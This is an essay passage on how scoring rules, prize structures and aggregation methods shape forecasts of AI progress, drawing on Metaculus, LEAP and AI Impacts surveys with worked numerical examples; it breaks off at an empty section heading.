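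In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that people who are paid a proper score but also want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. A small bonus is enough to cause this. Suppose the better score earns $10 on top of the usual Brier payment, and both forecasters believe 70%. Reporting 71% against an honest rival costs one cent on average and raises the expected bonus from $5 to $7. If the rival responds by going higher, it remains worthwhile to go higher still until the reports reach about 90%.

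Exaggeration of this kind can make well-calibrated forecasts look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who knows how competitive the forecasters are can adjust for it. An organiser of an AI panel would have to guess how much each expert cares about winning. And if every expert would report 100% whatever they believed, no adjustment can recover their beliefs from those reports.

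At least one contest winner has described doing this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### What contests do to information

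Sempere and Lawsen made the same criticism of the 2021 Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few places. They also pointed out that a contest based on relative accuracy discourages people from sharing what they know. For example, an employee of an AI company who has seen an unpublished benchmark result gains more by forecasting well and leaving the comment box empty than by explaining the forecast. This applies even to a proper relative score such as Metaculus' Peer score, which gives forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities but not to explain them. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have no comment, though other users can still learn something from the number itself.

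Forecasters could also mislead one another. In July 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem for forecasting contests, which were still small.

How an organiser combines scores also affects which questions people answer. Under an average Brier score, a forecaster who has averaged 0.09 so far should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, because even a perfect forecast would be expected to worsen the average. That range includes most of the interesting questions about AI in 2040.

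Metaculus avoids this by adding up Peer scores and counting an unanswered question as zero, but adding up scores rewards people for copying others' forecasts. If three people forecast 10%, 20% and 40%, someone who just enters their average of 23% scores 15 points above their average score if the milestone arrives and 1 point above it if it doesn't. When many people copy an old forecast, the combined forecast also responds more slowly to news. Metaculus therefore hides its Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions.

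### Metaculus' squared prizes

Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each forecaster's Peer scores over a tournament, squared the total, and divided the prize pool in proportion to these squares. A negative total earns nothing. This rule spreads the money much more evenly than a single prize would. In a student contest that Metaculus ran with RAND, a research organisation, the top five accuracy prizes that RAND lists range from $927 down to $615. If the contest used the squared rule, the winner's total score was only 23% higher than the fifth-placed student's.

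Squaring still rewards risk, because the expected square of a total is the square of its mean plus its variance. A guaranteed total of 100 points has a square of 10,000. A total that is equally likely to be 0 or 200 has the same mean, but its expected square is 20,000.

Scoring forecasters on many independent questions reduces this reward. If a forecaster correctly believes that each event has a 60% chance while everyone else reports 50%, an honest report earns 18 points when the event happens and loses 22 when it doesn't. The mean is 2 points per question, with a standard deviation of about 20. The median Peer score on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions is also 2. Over n independent questions, the mean total score grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n.

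| Number of questions | Share of expected square due to variance, independent scores | Same share, every pair of scores correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 83% | 93% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |
| 400 | 20% | 91% |
| 900 | 10% | 91% |

The table ignores the rule that a negative total earns nothing, and that rule encourages risk further. Metaculus says the method is "essentially proper" for a sufficiently large number of independent questions, and the middle column supports that. But a typical forecaster needs a very large number, and the RAND contest had only 21 questions. Better forecasters need fewer. For someone who averages 10 points per question, the variance's share of the expected square falls to half after about 20 questions.

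We can also work out the best report on a single question. Suppose the same forecaster is sure to earn a fixed number of points from the other questions, and the squares of everyone else's totals have about the same sum whatever happens.

| Points from other questions | Best report for someone who believes 60% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 61% |

A forecaster with few points to lose does best by putting as much probability on one outcome as Metaculus allows. The best strategy switches to a nearly honest report at about 220 points, which would take 110 questions to reach at 2 points each.

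The reason is that a point is worth more to someone who is already ahead. Raising a total from 0 to 1 adds 1 to its square, while raising it from 500 to 501 adds 1,001. As long as both totals stay positive and the forecaster isn't betting everything, their best report multiplies the true odds by

(expected total if the event happens) / (expected total if it doesn't)

With 500 points from independent questions, the two totals are about 522 and 471. The ratio of these totals is 1.11, and multiplying odds of 1.5 by it gives odds of 1.66, or the 62% probability in the table.

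The older prize rule was riskier. It paid in proportion to the exponential of the total score, multiplied by the share of the tournament that the forecaster had covered. The score was logarithmic and the exponential undid the logarithm, so on a single question the rule paid roughly in proportion to the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome, or to a power of it. That brings back the naive rule, under which an honest 30% earned less than 0%. Adding independent questions didn't help, because the exponential of a sum is a product, and exaggerating was still the best way to maximise each factor.

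### AI questions that come true together

Questions about AI are rarely independent. If models improve faster than expected in 2027, they will probably do better than expected on mathematics, coding and office work. A forecaster who expects faster progress than other forecasters do will therefore probably gain on all of these questions or lose on all of them.

The right-hand column of the variance table shows the effect of this correlation on a squared prize. With a correlation of only 0.1 between scores, variance still makes up 91% of the expected square after 900 questions. Correlation also changes the best report on a single question. Suppose the forecaster again expects 500 points from the other questions, but those questions are also about AI, so their total will be 600 if this milestone arrives and 350 if it doesn't. The best report for someone who believes 60% is now 78% instead of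 62%. In the extreme case, ten questions that always resolve the same way encourage honest reporting no more than one question does.

Metaculus can give less weight to tournament questions that are highly correlated with others, especially those in groups of related questions. Ten nearly identical questions with a weight of 0.1 each together count as one question, so a lucky guess about them can't dominate a tournament that also covers elections and epidemics. The weights are less useful in a tournament entirely about AI progress. Reducing every weight by the same factor leaves each forecaster's share of the prize unchanged, and no set of weights can remove the influence of a cause that affects every question.

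Correlation also makes it harder to identify the best forecaster. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) studies a contest that uses a method from online learning to pick, with high probability, a forecaster who is close to the best. If each event can be strongly correlated with up to b others, the number of events sufficient to guarantee this grows as b², so going from b = 1 to b = 10 multiplies it by 100. A contest might manage with fewer, but an AI panel with a few dozen related questions is unlikely to be anywhere near that number.

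### Awarding one prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add chance to the choice of winner, using a mechanism they call ELF. It works as follows for one question and n forecasters.

1. The organiser scores every report with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
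2. For each forecaster, the organiser subtracts the average score of the others.
3. The organiser divides the difference by n and adds 1/n. The results are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The organiser uses them as the forecasters' chances of winning and draws the winner.

Suppose two people report probabilities of 70% and 90% for an event. If the event happens, their scores are 0.91 and 0.99, so their chances of winning are 46% and 54%. If it doesn't, their scores are 0.51 and 0.19, and their chances are 66% and 34%. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and reports it expects to win 52% of the time. Reporting 95% to outdo the rival would cut that to 49%.

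When there are several questions, the organiser averages each person's chances of winning across them, or equivalently picks one question at random and runs the lottery on it. Honest reporting is strictly the best strategy however the questions are correlated, whatever the others report, and whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk. The most accurate forecaster also has the best chance of winning. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often without sometimes favouring the worse one.

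However, the best forecaster's chance of winning cannot exceed 2/n, which is 0.6% in a panel of 339 experts, compared with 0.3% for an average member. In practice the gap would be much smaller, since the best expert's Brier score might be 0.05 better than the average, which would raise the chance by only a twentieth. The lottery also doesn't save the organiser money on encouraging honest reports. With a $10,000 prize, an expert who reports a probability 20 percentage points from their belief loses $1.18 on average, the same as if the organiser had paid each of the 339 experts in proportion to their score, with $29.50 at stake for each.

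A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost certainly wins. But I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are independent, which few people would believe about AI. An organiser of an AI contest can keep the guarantee by using ELF, but then luck mostly decides the winner.

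Neither version works with the ordinary log score, which has no lower limit. An organiser would have to restrict the permitted forecasts, as Metaculus does, or use the Brier score.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Prizes tempt people to take risks, but payment in proportion to a score can make them too cautious. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes an event has a 75% chance of happening and receives $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. An honest report pays $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $81.25. A report of 50% pays $75 either way, and an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer it.

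Less cautious people instead report a probability somewhat different from the one they believe. For example, under the exponential utility function that Liu and Saona assume, someone who would accept $38 for certain in place of a coin flip for $100 does best to report about 68%. The table gives the certain sum that this person would value as highly as each report.

| Reported chance | Ordinary Brier payment | Adjusted payment |
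|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75.00 | $64.26 |
| 68% | $79.47 | $71.44 |
| 75% (the true belief) | $78.72 | $72.07 |

The last column uses a payment that makes honest forecasting the best strategy again. Liu and Saona show that a payment s is proper for a forecaster whose dislike of risk is θ when e^(−θs) behaves like an ordinary proper penalty. Here θ is 0.01 per dollar, and the payment is −100 × ln(0.368 + 0.632 × Brier score), which also runs from $0 to $100.

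The organiser needs to know θ to do this, which differs from person to person. Liu and Saona also work out which rules are proper for every level of risk aversion at once. Apart from special payments for reports of exactly 0% or 100%, there are two kinds. The first pays the same whatever the report. The second pays a fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. Under the second kind, someone who reports 51% earns the same as someone who reports 99%, so the organiser learns only which side of 50% they are on.

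To learn a forecaster's exact probability, the organiser can pay in chances of winning a prize, as ELF does. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes such a payment for a single forecaster. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays a fixed prize if the forecaster's penalty is below that number, and a smaller prize or nothing otherwise. With a Brier penalty, someone who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Anyone who prefers more money to less wants the highest overall chance of the larger prize, so in theory a dislike of risk no longer affects what they report.

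Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond in this way. The experimenters told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a red urn had been selected, then asked them to state it, so the honest answer was obvious. The students could win $8 under the binarized rule. All groups heard that accurate answers gave the best chance of winning, but they received different information about the numbers.

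| What participants saw | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives roughly doubled the number of false reports. Most of the errors in the group shown the incentives were towards 50%, and they averaged 17 percentage points. In another group, which learned the incentives gradually through feedback, false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. One participant who habitually answered 50% explained, "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

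A *Replication Report* on the study confirms the pull towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data, so it doesn't show that other people would behave the same way. LEAP's economists and computer scientists may understand such a rule better than the students did.

They too lose little by giving a cautious answer, though. An expert who believes that AGI has a 2% chance of arriving by 2028 but reports 12% raises their chance of winning from 4% to 23% if AGI arrives by then, and lowers it from 99.96% to 98.56% if it doesn't. Given the expert's own belief, the overall chance of winning falls by about one percentage point, which is easy to accept in order to reduce the risk of looking foolish. If many experts did this, the panel's estimate of the probability of very early AGI would be several times too high.

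Danz and colleagues' results suggest that an organiser should tell forecasters that honesty pays best, and give the numbers only if they ask. This works only if forecasters trust the organiser and honesty does pay best under the whole arrangement, including the prizes.

### What LEAP pays

LEAP offers experts $2,000 a year for twelve surveys, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters receive $83.33 and members of the public $8. On top of this flat pay, LEAP awards prizes for accuracy and for the best written rationales.

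As in the AI Impacts surveys, flat pay gives forecasters no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth or think hard. It does encourage busy people to take part. Based on the median times that Murphy and colleagues report, experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56, yet superforecasters spent twice as long on each survey. They evidently had other reasons to work hard, such as professional pride or the hope of a prize. Online experiments also suggest that paying for accuracy isn't always necessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who found that elaborate payment rules designed to reward honesty did not always produce better data than just asking people. But participants in that study reported beliefs that the experiment had given them, while LEAP's experts have to form their own.

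The institute could make part of the fee depend on accuracy, but the incentive would be weak. If it spread the whole $166.67 evenly across five questions, an expert who reported a probability 20 percentage points away from their belief on one of them would lose $1.33 on average. The reward for research would also be small. If $100 depended on the Brier score, an hour of reading that could move an expert from 50% to either 30% or 70% would raise their expected pay by $4.

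A different rule would pay the expert much more for the same hour of research. Liu and Saona discuss rules that maximise the incentive to do research when payments are capped. These rules pay the same for every report on one side of the starting belief. If the expert earns $100 for being on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise, the hour is worth $20. The organiser would get more research but would no longer have a reason to trust the exact number, because reports of 70% and 90% would earn the same.

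Accuracy prizes can offer a larger reward for the same budget, but they are the part of LEAP most exposed to the problems of contests. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that honest forecasting may no longer be the best strategy if payments are not linear in accuracy, and that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts. Their section on scoring doesn't give the number or size of the prizes. If many people win modest amounts, the distortion is probably small. If a few win thousands of dollars, an expert in the middle of the field would do better to bet on very fast or very slow progress on every question. Nearly all of LEAP's questions are about AI, so a consistent bet could win on most of them at once.

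Murphy and colleagues also promise that answering a question will never reduce anyone's chance of winning, which removes the temptation to skip hard questions. The promise is compatible with honesty if every answer adds a score between 0 and 1, since even a bad answer then adds something. If the institute instead kept the promise by counting below-average scores as zero, forecasters could exaggerate without risk.

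The rationale prizes have a different weakness, which is that they aren't proper scores. Human judges and AI models pick the best rationales in each survey, and an expert who suspects that the judges prefer a bold, coherent story may choose a forecast that fits one. The institute keeps the criteria secret so that nobody can write to them, but experts can still guess. It could reduce this risk by removing the forecasts from the rationales before judging them, although a good rationale usually makes the number easy to guess. The prizes do give people a reason to explain their thinking, which a contest on accuracy alone discourages. They also don't have to wait for a question to resolve, so on a question about 2040 they may be the only reward that an expert expects to see for many years.

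## Combining the forecasts into one estimate

Most readers see a single number that combines a panel's hundreds of forecasts. An aggregator can combine the same forecasts in several reasonable ways, and the resulting dates can differ by years.

### Four ways to combine answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5%, 30% and 80%. The median is the middle answer, 30%. The average of the probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool, is 38%. To get the geometric mean of odds, the aggregator turns each probability into odds (0.053, 0.43 and 4), multiplies them, and takes the cube root because there are three forecasts. The result is odds of 0.45, or a probability of 31%.

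These methods differ most in how they respond to extreme answers.

| Answers | Median | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 80% | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.5%, 30%, 80% | 30% | 37% | 17% |
| 5%, 30%, 99% | 30% | 45% | 57% |

An expert who moves from 5% to 0.5% barely changes the average but almost halves the geometric mean of odds. This sensitivity helps if the expert has strong evidence for 0.5%, but hurts if they typed a small number without much thought. The median doesn't change, which also limits how far one forecaster can shift the estimate by exaggerating.

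For dates, the aggregator can combine the chances that experts give to each year, or the years they give for each percentile. The fourth method averages those years. Suppose expert A spreads their probability evenly over 2027 to 2037, B over 2030 to 2070, and C over 2030 to 2090. Their medians are 2032, 2050 and 2060.

| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities for each year | 2033 | 2042 | 2060 |
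| Average the experts' percentiles | 2038 | 2047 | 2056 |
| Take the median of the experts' percentiles | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |

The median of the experts' medians is 2050, but the averaged distribution reaches 50% in 2042. A is certain that AGI will have arrived by then, B gives it a 30% chance and C gives it 20%, which averages to 50%. The averaged distribution is also the widest of the three, because it includes the disagreement between the experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

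Averaging forecasts in years works badly when some respondents give very large numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey. One group of respondents estimated how many years it would take for full automation of labour to become 50% likely. Their median answer was 70 years and their mean was about 784,000. A single answer of "never" would make the mean infinite.

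### Matching the method to the scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper scoring rule has a pooling method that suits it. The link is the slope G′(p) of the curve that defines the rule. At any report, this slope equals the difference between the forecaster's score if the milestone arrives and their score if it doesn't. The matching estimate p* is the one whose slope is the weighted average of the experts' slopes:

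G′(p*) = Σ wᵢ G′(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is expert i's forecast and wᵢ is the expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. For the Brier score, G′(p) is 2p − 1, which is linear, so p* is the ordinary average of the probabilities. For the log score, G′(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so the odds of p* are the geometric mean of the experts' odds. This is logarithmic pooling for a yes-or-no question.

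Neyman and Roughgarden call the matching estimate "max-min optimal" because of a guarantee it gives a middleman. Suppose an organiser pays a middleman $100 minus $100 times the Brier score of one forecast. The middleman knows nothing about AI, so hires the three experts above and pays each a third of what their own forecast would have earned under the same rule.

| Middleman's forecast | Profit if AGI arrives by 2035 | Profit if it doesn't |
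|---|---|---|
| 30% (the median) | −$1.25 | $15.42 |
| 38% (the average) | $9.72 | $9.72 |
| 50% | $22.75 | −$0.58 |

Only the average maximizes the middleman's worst-case profit, and with it the middleman earns the same profit whatever happens. This profit equals the amount by which the combined forecast beats the experts' average score, so the matching method gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking an expert at random.

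That guarantee is about the experts' scores and gives little reason to think 38% is a good estimate. If all three experts are far too optimistic, the average will be too. Neither of the main AI sources uses the matching method for its usual estimates. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score and Metaculus with the log score, but both mostly publish medians. This is slightly odd for Metaculus, because it chose the log score for its sensitivity to very small probabilities, but the median is the same whether the lowest forecasts are 1% or 0.1%.

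### Why an average can be too cautious

Averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a less well-calibrated one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give 80% happen 80% of the time. Suppose two experts are both well calibrated, always say either 80% or 20%, and rely on separate evidence about events that happen half the time. Out of 100 cases, the event happens in 50, and both experts say 80% in 32 of those (0.8 × 0.8 × 50). They also both say 80% in 2 of the 50 cases where it doesn't happen (0.2 × 0.2 × 50). So when both say 80%, the event happens in 32 of 34 cases, or 94% of the time, but their average is still 80%.

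The geometric mean of odds is also 80%, so it doesn't solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's 2010 proof that the average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated, and warn that averaging distributions may not be the most accurate way to combine LEAP's answers.

The usual correction is extremising, which moves the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, for example by raising its odds to a power above 1. In the example, squaring the odds of 4 gives the correct odds of 16, or 94%. But if the two experts had read the same paper and had no other evidence, 80% would already be correct and extremising would make the estimate overconfident. AI experts read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark results, so an aggregator should probably extremise their forecasts only a little.

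Extremising can move an AGI forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts both start from a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 20%. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify 36%. But extremising by squaring the odds lowers the estimate from 20% to 6%, because squaring is correct only if the experts started from 50%.

Many experts are also overconfident, so an average that is a bit too cautious may help offset this. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies from a wide range of fields. Far too many of the true values fell at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions.

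### Metaculus' two aggregates

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the Community Prediction as a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If three old forecasts say 20%, 25% and 30% and two new ones say 50% and 60%, the ordinary median is 30%. If each new forecast counts three times as much as an old one, the weighted median is 50%. The estimate can then respond to news even if most people never return to the question. But someone who still believes their old forecast and doesn't re-enter it gradually loses influence to people who update often, who may be the ones following AI news most closely.

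Metaculus also used to calculate a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with better records and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. It seems to have retired this aggregate, since its help page on scores mentions only the Community Prediction. Metaculus compared the two aggregates on resolved AI questions, apparently in 2023.

| | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | CRPS, 88 questions with a range of answers |
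|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The more elaborate method did better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on the others. According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the continuous AI questions where it did worst, and extremising made it more so. The Community Prediction had a clearer lead under the log score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily.

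Luck could explain much of the differences, because there were only 64 questions. Metaculus calculated that even a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 on them almost a quarter of the time. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a much smaller gap over all Metaculus questions, with scores of 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.127 for the Community Prediction. The results give little reason to extremise AGI dates, because the simpler median did at least as well on that kind of question.

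### LEAP's medians, mixtures and weights

LEAP publishes the median of its experts' answers for most questions but uses averages when several options must add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 20/60/20 and 10/30/60. The medians for the three scenarios are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to only 70%. The averages are 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 100%. On LEAP's own question about these scenarios, the average answer for rapid progress was 23% and the median was 20%.

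For questions that ask for percentiles, Murphy and colleagues also average the curves they fit to each expert's answers. They use beta curves if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, such as a percentage, and gamma curves if it has only one. On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave 18%, and the medians of the experts' lower and upper quartiles were 9% and 28%. The averaged distribution is wider, with quartiles of 7.3% and 34.6%.

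The wider range comes from disagreement between the experts. The variance of an averaged distribution is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. On this question, 53% of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 47% from disagreement, and the split was almost even across all such questions. Readers who see only the 9–28% range might mistake it for the panel's full uncertainty, although it leaves out most of the disagreement.

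The choice of method made less difference to the central estimates. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and the median of the averaged distribution was 22.8%.

The institute also weights its experts. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to improve the world and has long been concerned with risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. To correct this and other imbalances, the institute uses raking, a standard polling method that adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the sample resembles the target population on all of them. If the institute adjusted only for ties to effective altruism, each expert with such ties would count about 0.42 times as much as one without.

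Murphy and colleagues define these ties broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, so the weighting reduces the influence of some people who study the subject full-time. Reducing their influence doesn't necessarily make the panel more accurate. The weighting typically left a median unchanged, and the largest shift was 0.38 of a standard deviation of the experts' answers.

People from leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Weighting raised their share to 16%, so the few who answered have more influence on the panel's estimates.

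### How AI Impacts averages its curves

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on their probability distribution for when a milestone will be reached, fits a gamma curve to those points, and averages the respondents' curves at each year. It asks half of the respondents for the chance of reaching the milestone within a given number of years, and the other half for the number of years until that chance reaches a given level.

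The two wordings produce very different answers. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent in the second group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 20 years. In the first group, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The published curve combines both groups, so the date it gives depends partly on how many people received each wording.

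Adamczewski changed the analysis by replacing the average with the median, using curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points, and combining the question about tasks with the one about occupations.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
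| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Much of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the question about occupations, which Adamczewski found had received far less publicity. The effect of the median is clearest in the last column, where its 80% date is earlier than either of the original dates because the median ignores how sceptical the most sceptical respondents are. In all the cases he plotted, the median gave later dates than the average at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones.

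Neither result is obviously better. Opinions about full automation by 2080 or 2100 form two large groups, one near 0% and one near 100%. The average falls between them, where few respondents are, while the median can jump from one group to the other when a few people change their minds. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same result whether probabilities or years are combined.

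He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because, in almost any year, some respondents' fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they force the whole estimate to the same extreme. An aggregator can avoid this by raising every chance below, say, 1% to 1% and lowering every chance above 99% to 99%, but the result depends heavily on the limits. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the method gave about the same curve as the ordinary average.

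The new fitting method corrected some large errors but hardly changed the combined curve. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the original method turned this into 99.98%. This happened because the method minimised squared errors in probability, which treats 90% and 99.98% as fairly close. Adamczewski recommends a logarithmic penalty instead, for much the same reason that Metaculus prefers the log score.

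His most useful change may be to show the spread of answers, which no pooling method can show in a single number. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for about ten quantities from their field. The organiser already knows the true values or will soon learn them. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

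The organiser compares these shares, p, with the shares s that actually occurred, using

2n Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

where n is the number of questions. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.

For example, two experts might each answer ten questions. The first has one true value below their range, four in each of the middle intervals, and one above, which gives a score of about 0.83. The second has three below, two in each of the middle intervals, and three above, so their 90% ranges missed six of the ten true values and their score is about 0.002. The organiser multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, so that nobody gains by giving ranges too wide to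 be useful. Narrowness usually varies much less between experts than the score does, so the first expert would receive hundreds of times as much weight. The final estimate is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Nane and Cooke argue that ordinary scoring rules are unsuitable for weighting experts' forecasts, because rules that reward honesty don't necessarily reward quality. They compare two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days and use each probability from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a chance below 50%, it rains on 1% of days, and when the chance is above 50%, it rains on 99%. The second is badly calibrated but has a much better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

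The example supports weighting by calibration only if the aggregator uses the forecasts without adjusting them. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, so an aggregator who noticed the pattern could correct the numbers and get far better forecasts than the first forecaster's.

A panel on AGI could weight its experts by their results on short-term questions that have already resolved. But Cooke's test assumes that the questions are independent, which AI questions rarely are, so a single surprise could make an expert miss on all ten and lose almost all their weight. Ten questions are also too few to detect anything but large differences between experts.

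Weights can't remove errors that experts share. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Nane and Cooke looked at where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in those positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. The experts tended to be too high or too low on the same questions, so different weights would not have corrected much of the error.

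If the aggregator instead learns the weights from experience, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that a simple updating rule eventually does almost as well as the best fixed weights. The proof covers scoring rules with limited penalties, each used with its matching pooling method. The upper limit on the average shortfall per question shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A panel with only a few dozen resolved questions may do better with equal weights.

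### When combining leaves the incentives alone

Combining forecasts doesn't affect incentives as long as the organiser scores each person on their own report. Forecasters who care only about their scores then have no reason to mind whether the aggregator takes a median or an average, or adjusts the result by hand.

Paying forecasters for the accuracy of their combined estimate can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose three forecasters share a payment based on the Brier score of their average. One believes the probability is 40% and expects the others to report 10% and 20%. That forecaster does best by reporting 90%, which brings the average to 40%. This happens even though the Brier score is proper, because the organiser applies it to the average instead of to each person's forecast.

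A score that compares forecasters with the crowd can cause a similar problem if the crowd includes the person being scored. Suppose three people report 10%, 20% and 40%, and each person's score is their own log score minus the log score of the median. The middle person's report is the median, so they score zero whatever they report between 10% and 40%. Metaculus's older Relative score avoided this by comparing each forecaster with the median of everyone else.

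Forecasters can still cooperate against the organiser even when each is scored individually. If three experts who believe 5%, 30% and 80% agree to report 38% each, their combined Brier payment rises by $29.17 whatever happens, which is three times the middleman's profit. An organiser who publishes the average gets the same estimate as before but pays more for it, while one who publishes the median gets 38% instead of 30%. In both cases, the organiser can no longer see from the reports that the experts disagree.

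### Copying the crowd

A single forecaster can make the same kind of gain by copying others. Suppose three others forecast 5%, 30% and 80%. A forecaster who enters the geometric mean of their odds, which is equivalent to 31%, scores 30 points above their average log score on Metaculus' Peer scale, whether or not AGI arrives. Copying the Community Prediction doesn't offer quite the same guarantee, but the Community Prediction's Peer score is positive on average.

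A forecaster who copies the crowd's number may sincerely believe it, because they think the crowd knows more than they do, and a proper score rewards them for reporting what they believe. But the copy adds no information to the combined estimate. If three people forecast independently and 97 others copy their average, the published estimate appears to come from 100 people but has as much random error as an average of three. That error is about 58% of a single forecaster's, compared with 10% for 100 independent forecasts. Extremising such an estimate would make it overconfident, because most of the apparent agreement comes from copying.

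Metaculus's Relative score gave forecasters less reason to copy each other than the Peer score that replaced it. Anyone who entered the median of the others' forecasts received a Relative score of zero, so forecasters had to improve on that median to earn points. The Peer score rewards copying, so Metaculus now relies on other measures to discourage it.

Metaculus can give extra weight to the hidden period at the start of many tournament questions, before the Community Prediction appears. If that period counts for half of a question's coverage, someone who joins after it ends can get at most 50% coverage. Spot scores count only the forecast that stands at one moment, usually when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction. Copying it afterwards can't improve a forecaster's score, but neither can updating a forecast when news arrives, which is a serious drawback on a question that may stay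 open for decades.

Hidden periods can't do much to keep forecasts independent on the two best-known AGI questions, which have been open since 2020. New forecasters can see the current median before they enter a forecast, and they have probably read other published dates. An organiser who wants independent views could ask people for a forecast before showing them the crowd's, then let them revise it. The organiser could use the first forecasts to see what each person adds and the revisions to see how far they trust everyone else.

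## Revising and overriding the forecasts

Readers rarely see a panel's first estimate. Forecasters revise their forecasts, organisers correct odd answers, analysts adjust model outputs, and someone chooses the headline number. Scoring can reward honesty in these changes only if the organiser keeps the earlier version and scores whoever made the change.

### Forecasters who change their minds

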